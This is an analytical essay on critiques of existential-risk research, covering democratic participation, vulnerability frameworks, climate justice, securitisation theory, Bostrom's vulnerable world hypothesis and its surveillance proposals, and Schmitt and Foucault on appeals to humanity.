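- **Extinction ethics** asks how bad human extinction would be, and why.
- **Existential ethics** asks which forms of society are good, now and in the far future.
- **The study of catastrophic risks** asks what causes global catastrophes and how probable they are.
- **The study of extinction risks** asks what makes it more or less probable that everyone will die.

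People who disagree about ethics could then work together on the probabilities. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because future people would never exist. She and a total utilitarian could still use the same estimate of the risk from an engineered virus. The division would also prevent a common mistake by journalists, who report Ord's figure of 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction, although it covers every kind of existential catastrophe.

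Ethics becomes relevant again when someone decides which risks deserve money. A small cut in the risk of extinction is worth far more to someone who counts Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future people than to someone who counts only the people now alive. Cremer and Kemp accept that the four areas will overlap and that no risk analysis is free of values. Their proposal confines this ethical disagreement to decisions about spending, because it does not belong in estimates of probability.

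The division is less helpful for the permanent tyranny that Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe. It is not an extinction risk, and anyone who studies it as a danger has already judged it a bad form of society. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with the dystopias that most theories of value would reject, which would include permanent tyranny.

### Who decides?

Cremer and Kemp follow the political theorist Hélène Landemore in defining an elite as a group with decision-making power whose members would probably not have been chosen in a random draw from the population. They think existential risk researchers qualify, since most of them work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area and some have real influence. A report by the UN Secretary-General used the concept of existential risk, and a London think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, brought researchers' advice to the British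 government. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a billionaire-funded foundation, had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI (not all of them existential) and $99 million to work on biosecurity and pandemics.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the field's values are unusual is weaker. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 who replied were men. That tells us about the association's membership, not what existential risk researchers believe or what the public would think of transhumanism, and Cremer and Kemp concede that nobody knows how many people would accept its premises. They also accept that an unrepresentative view may be true, but argue that relying on a single such view is dangerous while nobody knows which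 view is right.

They give three reasons for making the field more democratic. The first is that everyone has a stake in whether humanity survives and what happens to it afterwards.

The second is that diverse groups make fewer mistakes. Lu Hong and Scott Page showed with a mathematical model that a varied group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of individually stronger ones who think alike. This is a good reason to bring anthropologists and engineers into research on how a pandemic might spread. The result does not help much with disagreements about values, because everyone in the model applies the same standard for what counts as a better solution.

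The third is that voters restrain governments. People are unlikely to approve a plan that could kill a large part of the electorate, and Cremer and Kemp cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely. Under its 1961 war plan, the elected American government was prepared to kill about 600 million people, but voters had never seen the plan. The case supports Cremer and Kemp's distrust of secrecy, but it also shows that elections alone are not enough to restrain a government.

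They want researchers to put policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies and then to a wider group of ordinary citizens. They note that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended extensive reforms, including laws against destroying ecosystems. They also want researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions openly, borrow better methods from climate science and disaster studies, and recruit colleagues with different backgrounds and beliefs.

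An assembly for the whole world would raise harder questions. If a lottery chose 1,000 members from eight billion people, about 350 would come from India and China, while a people of 3,000 could expect one member in roughly every 2,700 assemblies. It would represent humanity much better than a few philosophers do, but it would almost never include anyone from the peoples most easily overlooked. It would also include nobody from the future. Voters have a much stronger reason to prevent a catastrophe next year than one in 2500, and the critics' proposal has no procedure for dealing with that.

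### The argument about the paper

Cremer announced the paper in a post, also titled *Democratising Risk*, on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' main discussion site. She writes that the published text was the twenty-eighth version and that more than twenty people had reviewed drafts, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. She says that some senior scholars told the authors in private that they could lose funding if they criticised central figures, and that the same scholars tried to stop publication. She says she does not know whether the fear of losing funding was justified.

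Several funders replied that they did not object to criticism. MacAskill offered to fund in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Someone commenting on behalf of Open Philanthropy said that anyone who had warned that criticism would displease the organization did not speak for it. The head of another fund said the fund wanted to pay for critiques of popular ideas.

These replies deserve some weight, but they do not show that the warnings had no effect. A junior researcher whose application fails cannot find out whether her opinions were the reason. One commenter wrote anonymously that open disagreement would probably end any chance of being hired or funded. But Cremer did not name anyone who had tried to stop the paper, and another reader asked what exactly had been done to stop it. The thread is good evidence that researchers were afraid, as Beard and Torres also suggest,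 but not that any funder punished a critic.

The most detailed criticism came from a reader posting as Rubi, who called the paper poorly argued because it covered too much. Rubi wrote that the case against the techno-utopian approach was sometimes "merely asserted to exist", with a citation or two instead of an argument. The authors had said it was unclear why slowing some technologies and speeding up others would be more feasible than banning the dangerous ones. Rubi found it hard to believe that none of their twenty reviewers had given them a reason.

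An obvious reason is that a delay, unlike a ban, can still work despite a few breaches. There may be a good answer to this, but the paper should have included it.

Cremer and Kemp replied that they were not arguing against the techno-utopian approach, only listing questions its supporters had left open. They compared their paper to a research agenda and said that nobody expected the field's central works to answer every possible objection. The comparison with those works is fair, since Bostrom's 2002 paper dealt with "technological arrest" in a single sentence. But in their introduction they call the approach "too morally unrepresentative, methodologically flawed, and risky" to rely on, and that judgement needs more support than a list of open questions.

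Other readers thought the paper had wrongly presented Bostrom's conditional argument about surveillance as a recommendation. A later commenter reported that Émile Torres had originally been a co-author and suggested that this might explain why some reviewers took the draft as an attack. That may be right, but Torres's involvement doesn't affect whether the published arguments are sound.

Cremer's post also went further than the paper by calling for breaking up the large funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers, opening funding decisions to scrutiny and giving ordinary members more say over grants. One reader asked who could break up a private foundation, and who "we" were supposed to be. Critics of existential risk research often ask Ord and Bostrom who "humanity" is supposed to be.

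### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Better methods already existed when Cremer and Kemp complained about the old ones. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper they first presented at Cambridge in 2016, take a scheme from disaster studies and apply it to existential risk:

$$\text{risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{exposure}$$

A hazard is an outside source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the way people live or organise themselves, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the contact between the two, such as those houses standing in an earthquake zone. The multiplication sign means that all three are necessary, so a violent earthquake under an empty desert puts nobody at risk.

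Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they come about. Some are part of human existence, such as the need for food and air. Others arise from omission (nobody built a defence), negligence (people built something badly) or intention. Their example of an intended vulnerability is the American policy of being ready to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, even though warnings can be false. Planners accept a higher chance of accidental war to make the deterrent more convincing.

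They call their subject "boring apocalypses" because societies can collapse slowly, through many small failures, without any dramatic event. They also worry about easy technical solutions. A government that pays for more vaccine factories may think it has dealt with pandemics and never repair the health system needed to deliver the vaccines.

The scheme adds nothing for a few hazards. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if a physics experiment destroyed the planet, it would not matter how well people had organised their hospitals. The scheme also fits human-made dangers less neatly than natural ones. An earthquake comes from outside society, but governments start nuclear wars, and the institutions that leave people vulnerable to such a war may also make it likely.

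### A famine after a nuclear war

Suppose smoke from burning cities blocks enough sunlight to ruin harvests. Someone who asks what could kill us will study how much smoke rises, how long it stays up and how far temperatures fall. To explain why it would kill so many people, they also have to study what people do with the food that is left.

In an invented example, there are eight billion people before the war, and farms grow enough crops to feed 12 billion if people ate all of them. A third of the crop goes to livestock, fuel and waste. The smoke then halves the harvest, leaving enough for at most six billion. The table leaves out deaths from the war itself and the food people would get from animals.

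| What people do after the war | People with enough food | People without |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the crop still goes to livestock, fuel and waste | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| People eat the whole crop, but exporting countries keep their surplus | 5 billion | 3 billion |
| People eat the whole crop and share it | 6 billion | 2 billion |
| They also have stores and emergency foods for 2 billion | 8 billion | none |

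In the second row, countries with three billion people have enough crops to feed four billion and refuse to export the surplus. The other five billion people have enough crops for two billion.

The smoke is equally thick in every row, yet the number of people who go hungry ranges from zero to half the world. Liu and colleagues list several of the causes. The world depends on a few staple crops, governments have invested little in alternative foods, and no institution could make exporters share. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about ordinary famines, in which people often starve even when there is food, because they cannot afford it or have lost their right to it.

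An existential risk researcher could reply that even the first row leaves four billion people alive. Social arrangements greatly change the size of the catastrophe, but no row shows extinction. That is a fair answer to anyone who claims that vulnerability decides everything. Still, researchers who stop once they have established that somebody would survive miss the value of saving many more people. A food reserve that could save two billion people would be worth building even if it had no effect on the survival of the species.

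The situation in the first row might not last, either. Four billion starving people would not remain passive, and governments that still had nuclear weapons might fight over the remaining grain. Liu and colleagues are mainly concerned with such chains of events, in which a society survives one disaster but loses the means to survive the next.

### Do risk factors already cover this?

Ord has an answer to the charge that his framework ignores social and political causes. Besides the risks themselves, he recognises risk factors, which make an existential catastrophe more probable without directly causing one. Bad institutions and war between great powers are both examples.

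Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the existential risk this century is 15 per cent if the great powers stay at peace and 20 per cent if they fight, and that there is a one-in-five chance of war. The total risk is

$$0.8 \times 15\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 16\%$$

which is close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 6. The possibility of war adds one percentage point. That is ten times the risk he assigns directly to nuclear war or to climate change. On these numbers, a diplomat who made war between great powers impossible would do far more for humanity's survival than an engineer who deflected every asteroid.

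The framework can therefore give a political cause a very high priority. Cremer and Kemp object that Ord still puts direct risks first, and that whether a risk counts as direct depends on how complete-sounding a story someone can tell about it killing everyone. They think this has favoured speculative dangers such as AI over climate change, for which there is much more evidence. If Ord does favour direct risks in practice, his own arithmetic doesn't justify this, since a percentage point of risk is equally bad whatever its source.

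They would rather ask how much climate change raises the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world, than whether it "is" an existential risk. This is almost exactly what the concept of a risk factor covers, so the two sides are closer here than the dispute over the paper suggests.

They still disagree about how much anyone can know. To arrive at the 15 and 20 per cent in the example, somebody would have to judge how wars start, what they destroy and how survivors behave. Cremer and Kemp point out that economists struggle to predict growth a year ahead, and they consider it an open question whether one catastrophe can redirect the whole of history. Some effects also depend on how risks combine. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet may be fairly safe while the aircraft keep flying, but if a war grounded them, the suppressed warming would return quickly,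 when people were least able to cope. Separate estimates for war and for climate engineering would miss that danger.

### When people do not do their share

Risk factors and vulnerabilities describe what people do, but not what they owe one another. *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* (McLaughlin 2024) looks at climate change. Philosophers of justice have written a great deal about what people owe one another in that case but almost nothing about extinction, which climate protesters often talk about.

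One possible explanation is that the protesters are wrong. Ord found it "difficult to see" how even 13 degrees of warming could directly threaten humanity's existence, and MacAskill expects rich countries to adapt to seven to ten degrees. McLaughlin thinks such confidence is misplaced, though he doesn't claim that extinction is likely. Few scientists have studied warming on that scale, and the greater danger may be indirect, through wars, epidemics and failures in several systems at once.

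His own explanation is that philosophers of climate justice first set a strict limit on how much harm climate change may do, and then argue about who should pay to stay within it. Darrel Moellendorf, for example, says that warming must not slow the reduction of global poverty. A world that kept to such a limit would be nowhere near extinction, so the question of extinction never arises.

But the world has not kept to the limits, and McLaughlin argues that philosophers should now ask what people may do when others fail in their duties, a question for nonideal theory. He doubts two reasons for thinking that causing extinction would be a distinct wrong. The first is that humanity has a value of its own, and the second, suggested by Scheffler, is that people need to expect a human future to find their lives meaningful. Assigning a single value to an "undifferentiated humanity" is hard to reconcile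 with a theory concerned with how some groups have dominated others. And many young people are anxious about the climate, but they have mostly responded with fear and anger, not the general apathy that Scheffler predicts.

McLaughlin thinks the most promising possibility is that extreme danger may justify more disruptive protest. Andreas Malm, a Swedish writer and activist, defends letting the air out of the tyres of high-emitting cars and sabotaging fossil-fuel equipment. Many people think protesters should break the law only openly and peacefully, and should accept their punishment. McLaughlin notes that even John Rawls, the American philosopher who gave the best-known account of this ideal, required it only in a nearly just society, and a state that contributes heavily to climate change probably isn't one. Injustice well short of catastrophe might therefore already permit less polite methods,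 so the threat of extinction would affect how far protesters may go. McLaughlin leaves open how far that is. Talk of an emergency can excuse too much, and sabotage might drive away the supporters a mass movement needs.

Writers also judge the same facts differently depending on whether they ask about risk or about justice. MacAskill writes that "we are making great progress on climate change". Henry Shue, a philosopher of climate justice, calls the political response "shamefully and pathetically unambitious". As McLaughlin notes, longtermists do not deny that the world will miss its targets. MacAskill is comparing the present with the worse course the world might have taken, and an estimate of future temperatures can confirm his claim. Shue is comparing it with what governments owed to the people they were harming, so no such estimate could refute his.

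Ord deliberately avoids Shue's kind of argument. He says that protecting humanity's future belongs to neither left nor right, and that it would be a "disaster" for the issue to end up on one side of a political divide. This is sensible advice for asteroid defence, which both sides can support at little cost. It is much harder to follow on climate change, because cutting emissions costs some people far more than others. A researcher who refuses to discuss who should pay is not neutral, because that leaves the costs where they already fall.

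### More variables or a political theory?

The field has absorbed much of this criticism. Beard and Hobson's 2024 *Anthology of Global Risk* reprints both *Democratising Risk* and the paper by Liu and colleagues, and introduces the Liu paper's treatment of vulnerability and exposure as "now widely adopted". In May 2021, Cremer and Kemp counted 24 citations of the Liu paper, against 1,046 for Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk. Other chapters of the anthology discuss democracy and how to involve citizens in policy. An anthology from the Cambridge centre does not represent the whole field, but it does make these critiques part of what newcomers read.

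Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, still groups possible causes by hazard, separating outside threats, such as an asteroid, from human-made ones, such as war or a physics accident. This is a reasonable way to list what could kill everyone, and it does not leave society out, since war is a social cause. But a classification by hazard is a poor guide to weaknesses that would make many different hazards worse, such as dependence on a few crops.

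Adding social variables answers the critics who wanted better explanations, but it does not fully answer those who wanted political theory. For example, Liu and colleagues' tables list distrust of government as a cultural vulnerability, because people who distrust officials may ignore them in an epidemic. Imagine two countries where equally few people trust the health ministry, in one because a rumour misled them and in the other because the ministry once experimented on them without their consent. A model of the epidemic might predict the same number of deaths in both, but calling distrust a weakness in the second country takes the ministry's side. That country needs a ministry that its citizens can hold to account, whereas the first needs better information.

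Liu and colleagues come close to addressing this problem when they discuss New Orleans. After Hurricane Katrina, the American government paid to rebuild the city and encouraged residents to return, although the city remained in danger. They call such behaviour dysfunctional from the point of view of existential risk, but add that people have legitimate reasons of history and identity for living in dangerous places. Residents could learn from a measurement of exposure how much danger they would be in, but it would not settle whether anyone may make them leave.

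Much useful work doesn't depend on answering questions like that. Engineers designing emergency foods and economists calculating how large a grain reserve the world would need require only a good model of who would go hungry. Political theory becomes unavoidable when the reserve is too small. In the famine described above, two billion people would have nothing to eat even if the whole harvest were shared. If the reserve could feed only one billion of them, somebody would have to decide which billion went without, and a more accurate measure of vulnerability would not give anyone the right to decide.

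## What happens to politics when humanity is the thing to be secured?

In a real famine, a government would probably declare an emergency and send soldiers to collect the grain before anyone had settled who had the right to decide. In the 1990s Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and their colleagues in Copenhagen developed a theory of how leaders get people to accept such exceptional measures by presenting an issue as a threat to survival. They called this process securitisation.

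### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Suppose a president announces that speculators are hoarding grain and that the nation will not survive the winter. The president is the speaker, the hoarding is the threat, and the nation is the referent object, the thing whose survival is said to be at stake. The president then asks for exceptional measures, such as the power to search homes without a warrant. Parliament and the public are the audience, and the attempt to securitise the harvest fails if they refuse.

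All of this applies whether or not the hoarders exist. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes Wæver's remark that being a security issue is "a quality, not of threats but of their handling". An imaginary danger can start a war, while most governments leave road accidents, which kill more than a million people a year, to traffic departments.

Many scholars therefore advise reserving the language of security for military threats. *Climate Change and Global Security* (2022), an article in an international law journal, lists the usual fears: more power for the executive, suspended rights, secrecy, state violence and a weaker rule of law. But many government agencies and international institutions already treat climate change as a security issue, as the article also notes, so scholars will not keep the word out of politics by avoiding it themselves.

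### A security policy for humankind

Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, wanted to use securitisation for good. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy whose main purpose would be the survival of humanity. It covers only dangers that people create and that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to human extinction, so it excludes asteroids.

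Sears compared securing humanity with two existing kinds of policy. National security protects states, and human security, an idea the United Nations promoted in the 1990s, protects individual people from threats such as hunger and violence. Sears thought both had serious limitations as protection against existential threats, and that national security could make those threats worse. For example, a nuclear arsenal may deter an invasion of the country that owns it while adding to the chance of a war that kills people everywhere.

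Existential security makes humankind the referent object. Sears wanted states and global institutions to provide it through mutual restraint and greater resilience, and to plan across generations. (Ord's "existential security" is a condition of lasting low risk, whereas Sears means a way of making policy.)

*International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* argues that humanity's capacity to destroy itself amounts to a material revolution, which overturns established ideas about security and survival. One such idea is that a state becomes safer by arming more heavily than its neighbours. Once the world's arsenals could kill everyone, more weapons might also endanger the state that built them.

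### Three objections

In *Existential security*, part of a special section on Sears's work in the journal *Global Policy*, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit him with opening up a subject that existential risk researchers had hardly examined, then raise three objections.

One criticism is that the term "humanity" hides divisions between people. For centuries, people who considered themselves civilised called others savages and saw them as part of nature rather than humanity. Today the term usually includes everyone, but treating everyone as one vulnerable population hides that some people produce the dangers and others suffer most from them.

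A sceptic could answer that "the nation" also hides divisions, yet a country can still defend itself. But citizens of a country can often object through courts and elections when national security measures harm them too much. The islanders who might lose their home to a deliberate volcanic eruption would have no comparable institutions at the level of humanity.

The second objection is that risks differ from threats. An army massing on the border is a threat, which ends when the army goes home. A risk is a condition in which harm might arise later, so there is always an earlier condition to control. A government worried about engineered viruses could begin by controlling the machines that make DNA, then restrict training in how to use them, then restrict publications, and eventually monitor the students. Hobson and Corry fear a politics of "total risk-security" that could spread into everything.

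Risk is the milder idea in one respect, though. Engineers and insurers accept some risk because removing all of it would cost too much. This limit on reducing risk disappears only when the stakes are so large that almost any reduction is worth almost any sacrifice.

On Bostrom's figures, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives, so a policy that killed ten million people would break even if it reduced the risk by a ten-millionth of a point. On Thorstad's high-risk figures, it would have to reduce the risk by 0.02 points, 200,000 times as much. Bostrom doesn't propose any such policy, but Hobson and Corry's worry about limitless protection applies better to astronomical estimates of future value than to the idea of risk itself.

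Their third objection is that people who treat an issue as a matter of security also adopt the state's way of thinking. Sears believed that the logic of security stays the same whatever it protects. Hobson and Corry reply that this logic took shape from about 1940, above all in the United States, as institutions of national security replaced ministries of war, and that it developed further in the Cold War. It assumes a sovereign state with enemies. Wæver originally aimed his theory at scholars who wanted to call poverty or the environment a security issue without considering how this "us and them" thinking would affect those subjects.

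Nobody is sovereign over the whole planet, so a policy of existential security would need a world state or, more probably, depend on a few powerful countries that claimed to act for everyone. Hobson and Corry warn of "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Sears's scheme is open to this objection because it leaves much of the work to states.

### Schmitt on those who speak for humanity

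Hobson and Corry call this danger the "Schmittian lesson". Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, argued in the 1932 edition of *The Concept of the Political* that politics rests on the distinction between friends and enemies. In his view, humanity as a whole cannot fight a war because it has no enemy, at least on this planet. A state that claims to fight for humanity is still fighting other human beings, and it claims the word "humanity" for its own side while denying it to them.

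Schmitt thought war could become more cruel when people believe they are fighting an enemy of humanity, since they may not think they owe such an enemy humane treatment. Adapting a saying of the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, he wrote that anyone who invokes humanity wants to cheat.

Schmitt gave this warning as part of an attack on the League of Nations and the powers that had defeated Germany. The Nazi Party, which he later joined, murdered millions of people without pretending to act for humanity. Its crimes show that people are no safer when governments stop appealing to humanity. The warning has little force against plans to stop an asteroid, because an asteroid has no humanity to deny. It becomes relevant when someone claims that certain people stand in the way of humanity's survival.

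### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, and notes that people cannot un-invent a technology.

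Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have warned other physicists without spreading the secret, and they would have discovered it anyway. Sooner or later, somebody would have destroyed a city, and others would have followed.

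The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology continues to develop, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its most serious problems of cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

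Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which need not be existential, is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The table shows the vulnerabilities he distinguishes and the remedies he discusses.

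| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Almost anyone can cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| Powerful states have strong reasons to strike first | Missile submarines become easy to find, so neither side can count on being able to retaliate | Global governance |
| Very many people gain by doing slight harm | Warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of 3 | Global governance and ordinary enforcement |
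| An invention has a danger that nobody has noticed | A physics experiment destroys the planet | More caution, if those who come later are cautious too |

Bostrom considers two other solutions and thinks they offer little general protection. Stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and, on his definition, an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. He suggests that if the danger is a weapon anyone can use, halving the number of people willing to use it might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

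He gets this figure from uncertainty about the weapon. If each user could kill a million people, it would take about 1,200 attackers to reach 1.2 billion deaths. If each could kill a billion, two would be enough. Suppose that the number of attackers required could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each power of ten equally likely, and that 8,000 people are willing. Persuading half of them to give up the idea prevents devastation only if the number required lies between 4,000 and 8,000. The chance of that is

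$$\frac{\log_{10} 2}{4} \approx 0.075$$

or 7.5 per cent.

That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extreme policing might involve. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts a "freedom officer" to anything suspicious. The officer can then send the police or a drone. At $140 per person, watching eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year.

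Bostrom finds it plausible that, if nuclear weapons were easy to make, more than one person in a million would use one whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000 people. He also expects that, after the destruction of several great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would put 800,000 innocent people in prison.

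Even this would require remarkable accuracy. If the system caught every plotter but wrongly accused one innocent person in a hundred, it would accuse 80 million innocent people, or 10,000 for each plotter. To reduce that to a hundred innocent people for each plotter, it could wrongly accuse only one innocent person in 10,000.

Every country would have to take part, because a single virus released anywhere might kill billions. Bostrom calls a state that refused, perhaps because it valued its citizens' privacy, "a delinquent member of the international community". Schmitt's warning fits this case closely, since a country could become an enemy of humanity by following its own constitution. But if one person could kill billions, the refusing state's neighbours would have good reason to complain, and Schmitt gives them no way to tell a sincere complaint from a pretext.

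Bostrom adds that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Hobson and Corry fear this outcome.

### Is Bostrom recommending it?

Hobson and Corry overstate Bostrom's position when they write that he advocates extensive exceptional measures as a matter of urgency. He says his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against surveillance and global governance. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people timid and conventional, and that a captured world government might end political progress. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns. He also lists much milder measures, such as background checks for some laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored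 companies make DNA to order so that customers don't need their own machines. Governments already regulate explosives in a similar way.

But Bostrom does say the hypothesis is an additional reason to develop these powers, and his argument about timing is a reason to develop them early. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain how to kill millions with it the next. The world would have hours or days to respond, but a surveillance system would take years to build. He suggests states could in theory build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, though he admits even this could make oppression more likely.

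After securitisation, there is usually an ordinary politics to return to. The president who searches homes for grain can stop after the next harvest. A system built to guard against unknown inventions has no such end, because nobody can ever show that no dangerous inventions remain to be discovered. Somebody would also have to decide when to switch the system on. Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, so that person would come close to being the sovereign of the world. Arendt's remarks about the officials of total control suggest that the same person might also be the most likely to misuse the system.

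Anyone arguing for building the whole system in advance must therefore show that a black ball is possible and also estimate how likely the system is to produce a permanent tyranny, which the field already counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system would cut the chance of a black ball causing an existential catastrophe from 3 per cent to 1 per cent but had a 5 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad should refuse to build it. Bostrom leaves this comparison out of his paper, so it cannot show that anyone should build the Panopticon.

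### Arguments of humanity

People may not wait for such a comparison if they are frightened enough. In *Menschheit als Argument* ("Humanity as an Argument"), published in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, the political theorist Cord Schmelzle (2020) asks what would happen if belief in existential risks became widespread. For his purposes, people only have to regard the danger as foreseeable, preventable and existential, whether or not it is real.

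Ordinary appeals to security often fail because people value other things too. In the 2000s, for example, many Germans used the slogan "Freedom instead of fear" to oppose a plan to store everyone's communications data. Schmelzle thinks appeals to humanity's survival are more powerful because they present survival as a "meta-value", a condition for realising every other value, including freedom. He also relies on Scheffler's point that the meaning of much of what people do depends on humanity having a future.

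Such an argument can make disagreement look illegitimate, give someone new powers, and discredit institutions that fail to provide protection. Schmelzle traces these effects through three relationships.

Citizens normally leave the common good to the state and get on with their own lives. When they conclude that the state has failed, they may take the responsibility back. Schmelzle quotes a participant in a Swedish study of people ashamed of flying, who had realised that politicians would not solve climate change and decided to live differently. Others might feel entitled to act against fellow citizens, like the activists who damaged about 80 large cars in Manchester. Schmelzle expects such actions to provoke a backlash that makes political solutions harder.

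Governments can use a threat to humanity's survival to take away citizens' rights, and in 2020 they took rights away over a virus that came nowhere near ending humanity. Citizens can also use such a threat to challenge the government's legitimacy. If a state is legitimate only as long as it keeps people alive, a slow democracy that depends on compromise may lose its claim to rule.

Schmelzle considers three possibilities for relations between states. States might cooperate more, although climate change has led to little such cooperation. International organisations might extend their own powers, as the UN Security Council did after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the World Health Organization did during the SARS outbreak of 2003. Or each state might look after itself. One might invade another to stop it from cutting down a rainforest, or might spray particles into the upper atmosphere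 without consulting others, in order to cool the planet. Another state might then use force to stop the spraying.

Schmelzle concludes that the political damage from climate change could begin before the worst physical damage, as soon as enough people believed that humanity was in danger. These are scenarios rather than findings, and the pandemic supports them only in part, because most governments eventually lifted their restrictions. But the pandemic emergency ended, whereas Anders pointed out that people can never forget how to build the bomb. Emergency powers adopted against such a lasting danger would have no obvious end date.

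The idea of a meta-value is also weaker than it looks. Being alive is a condition for everything else I value, but I still cross a busy road to buy a book. I accept a tiny risk of death because giving up everything slightly risky would leave me with little to live for. Similarly, a society can regard survival as the condition of freedom and still refuse to give up much of its freedom for a tiny reduction in risk. Schmelzle is describing an argument that might persuade people, so its flaws are worth pointing out.

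He hopes that the threat to democracy will bring more people into the fight against climate change, including some who do not believe that the end is near. They could in principle support climate policy to avoid the political upheaval. But anyone who thinks the science is wrong could prevent the upheaval more easily by persuading everyone else that there is nothing to fear.

### The power to kill life itself

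Schmelzle worries that states will use the danger to gain power. The French philosopher Michel Foucault thought that the means of extinction might also undermine the state's power. In a lecture in March 1976, he contrasted the older power of the sovereign, who rules over life by being able to kill, with a newer biopower, which keeps populations alive through measures such as public health campaigns. Biopolitics, the government of people as living beings, combines the two. The idea helped him explain how the Nazi state could be obsessed with the health of its own population while exterminating others.

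Foucault then digressed to the atomic bomb. A sovereign who uses it is exercising the old right to kill, but this weapon "is also the power to kill life itself". A government that wiped out life would destroy the population it was supposed to protect, and its own power too. He also saw the opposite danger, a biology powerful enough to create viruses nobody could control. Two years earlier, soon after scientists first recombined DNA in a living organism, he had warned an audience in Rio de Janeiro that an "absolute biological weapon" might be possible.

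In the 2025 article *The Power to Kill Life Itself*, Zimmer tries to complete this thought. The first atomic bombs fitted Foucault's theory well. In 1947 the American military chiefs asked for about 400, which they thought would be enough for "killing a nation". The hydrogen bombs of the 1950s were different because a war fought with them might kill everyone. According to Zimmer, a state with a large hydrogen arsenal can either use all the violence it can and risk ending human life, or hold back and give up the unrestrained violence that traditionally defined sovereignty.

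If so, biopolitics loses one of the two powers it was built on. Zimmer thinks this may be why Foucault never developed the theory. In January 1976 Foucault called sovereignty an "absolutely constitutive" part of modern power. By June he said that political theory still needed to "cut off the king's head", and within a few years he had largely stopped using the word biopolitics. Zimmer admits that any explanation is speculative. Foucault seems to have discussed nuclear weapons only three times, and he had many other reasons to change his mind.

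The claim that hydrogen bombs made sovereignty obsolete is too strong. Zimmer quotes the sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate violence in its territory. Zimmer then drops the word "legitimate" and argues that no state can have this monopoly when someone elsewhere could kill all its people. But a foreign government that could destroy Lyon with a missile would still have no authority to arrest people or collect taxes there. States with hydrogen bombs have also continued to fight ordinary wars, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. Hobson and Corry ask Sears whether national security is really obsolete or we only wish it were, and the same question applies to Zimmer.

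Zimmer argues more broadly that political thinkers used to take the survival of the species for granted. A city that governed itself badly might be destroyed, but other people would remain to learn from its mistakes. Zimmer finds this thought in drafts for a book that Arendt never finished, where she asked whether politics was still compatible with preserving life. Now the survival of the species depends on politics, so one mistake could leave nobody to learn from it.

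Zimmer also finds in Foucault a way to speak of humanity that avoids some of Schmitt's suspicion. Foucault distrusted anyone who claimed to speak for Man, but he made an exception for J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Because the nuclear danger affected everyone, a physicist's specialist knowledge allowed him to speak about everyone's situation. This humanity came into existence in the 1950s as the people whom the same war could kill, and belonging to it doesn't depend on a theory of human nature.

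Zimmer borrows Foucault's term "absolute savants" for the successors of the atomic scientists, including today's artificial intelligence researchers, synthetic biologists and people who work on reflecting sunlight back into space. They can speak with authority about what their inventions might do to everyone. But knowing about a danger does not give anyone the authority to decide what to do about it. Oppenheimer could describe what a bomb would do to a city, but he could not work out from physics who ought to control it. Cremer and Kemp would leave that decision to citizens.

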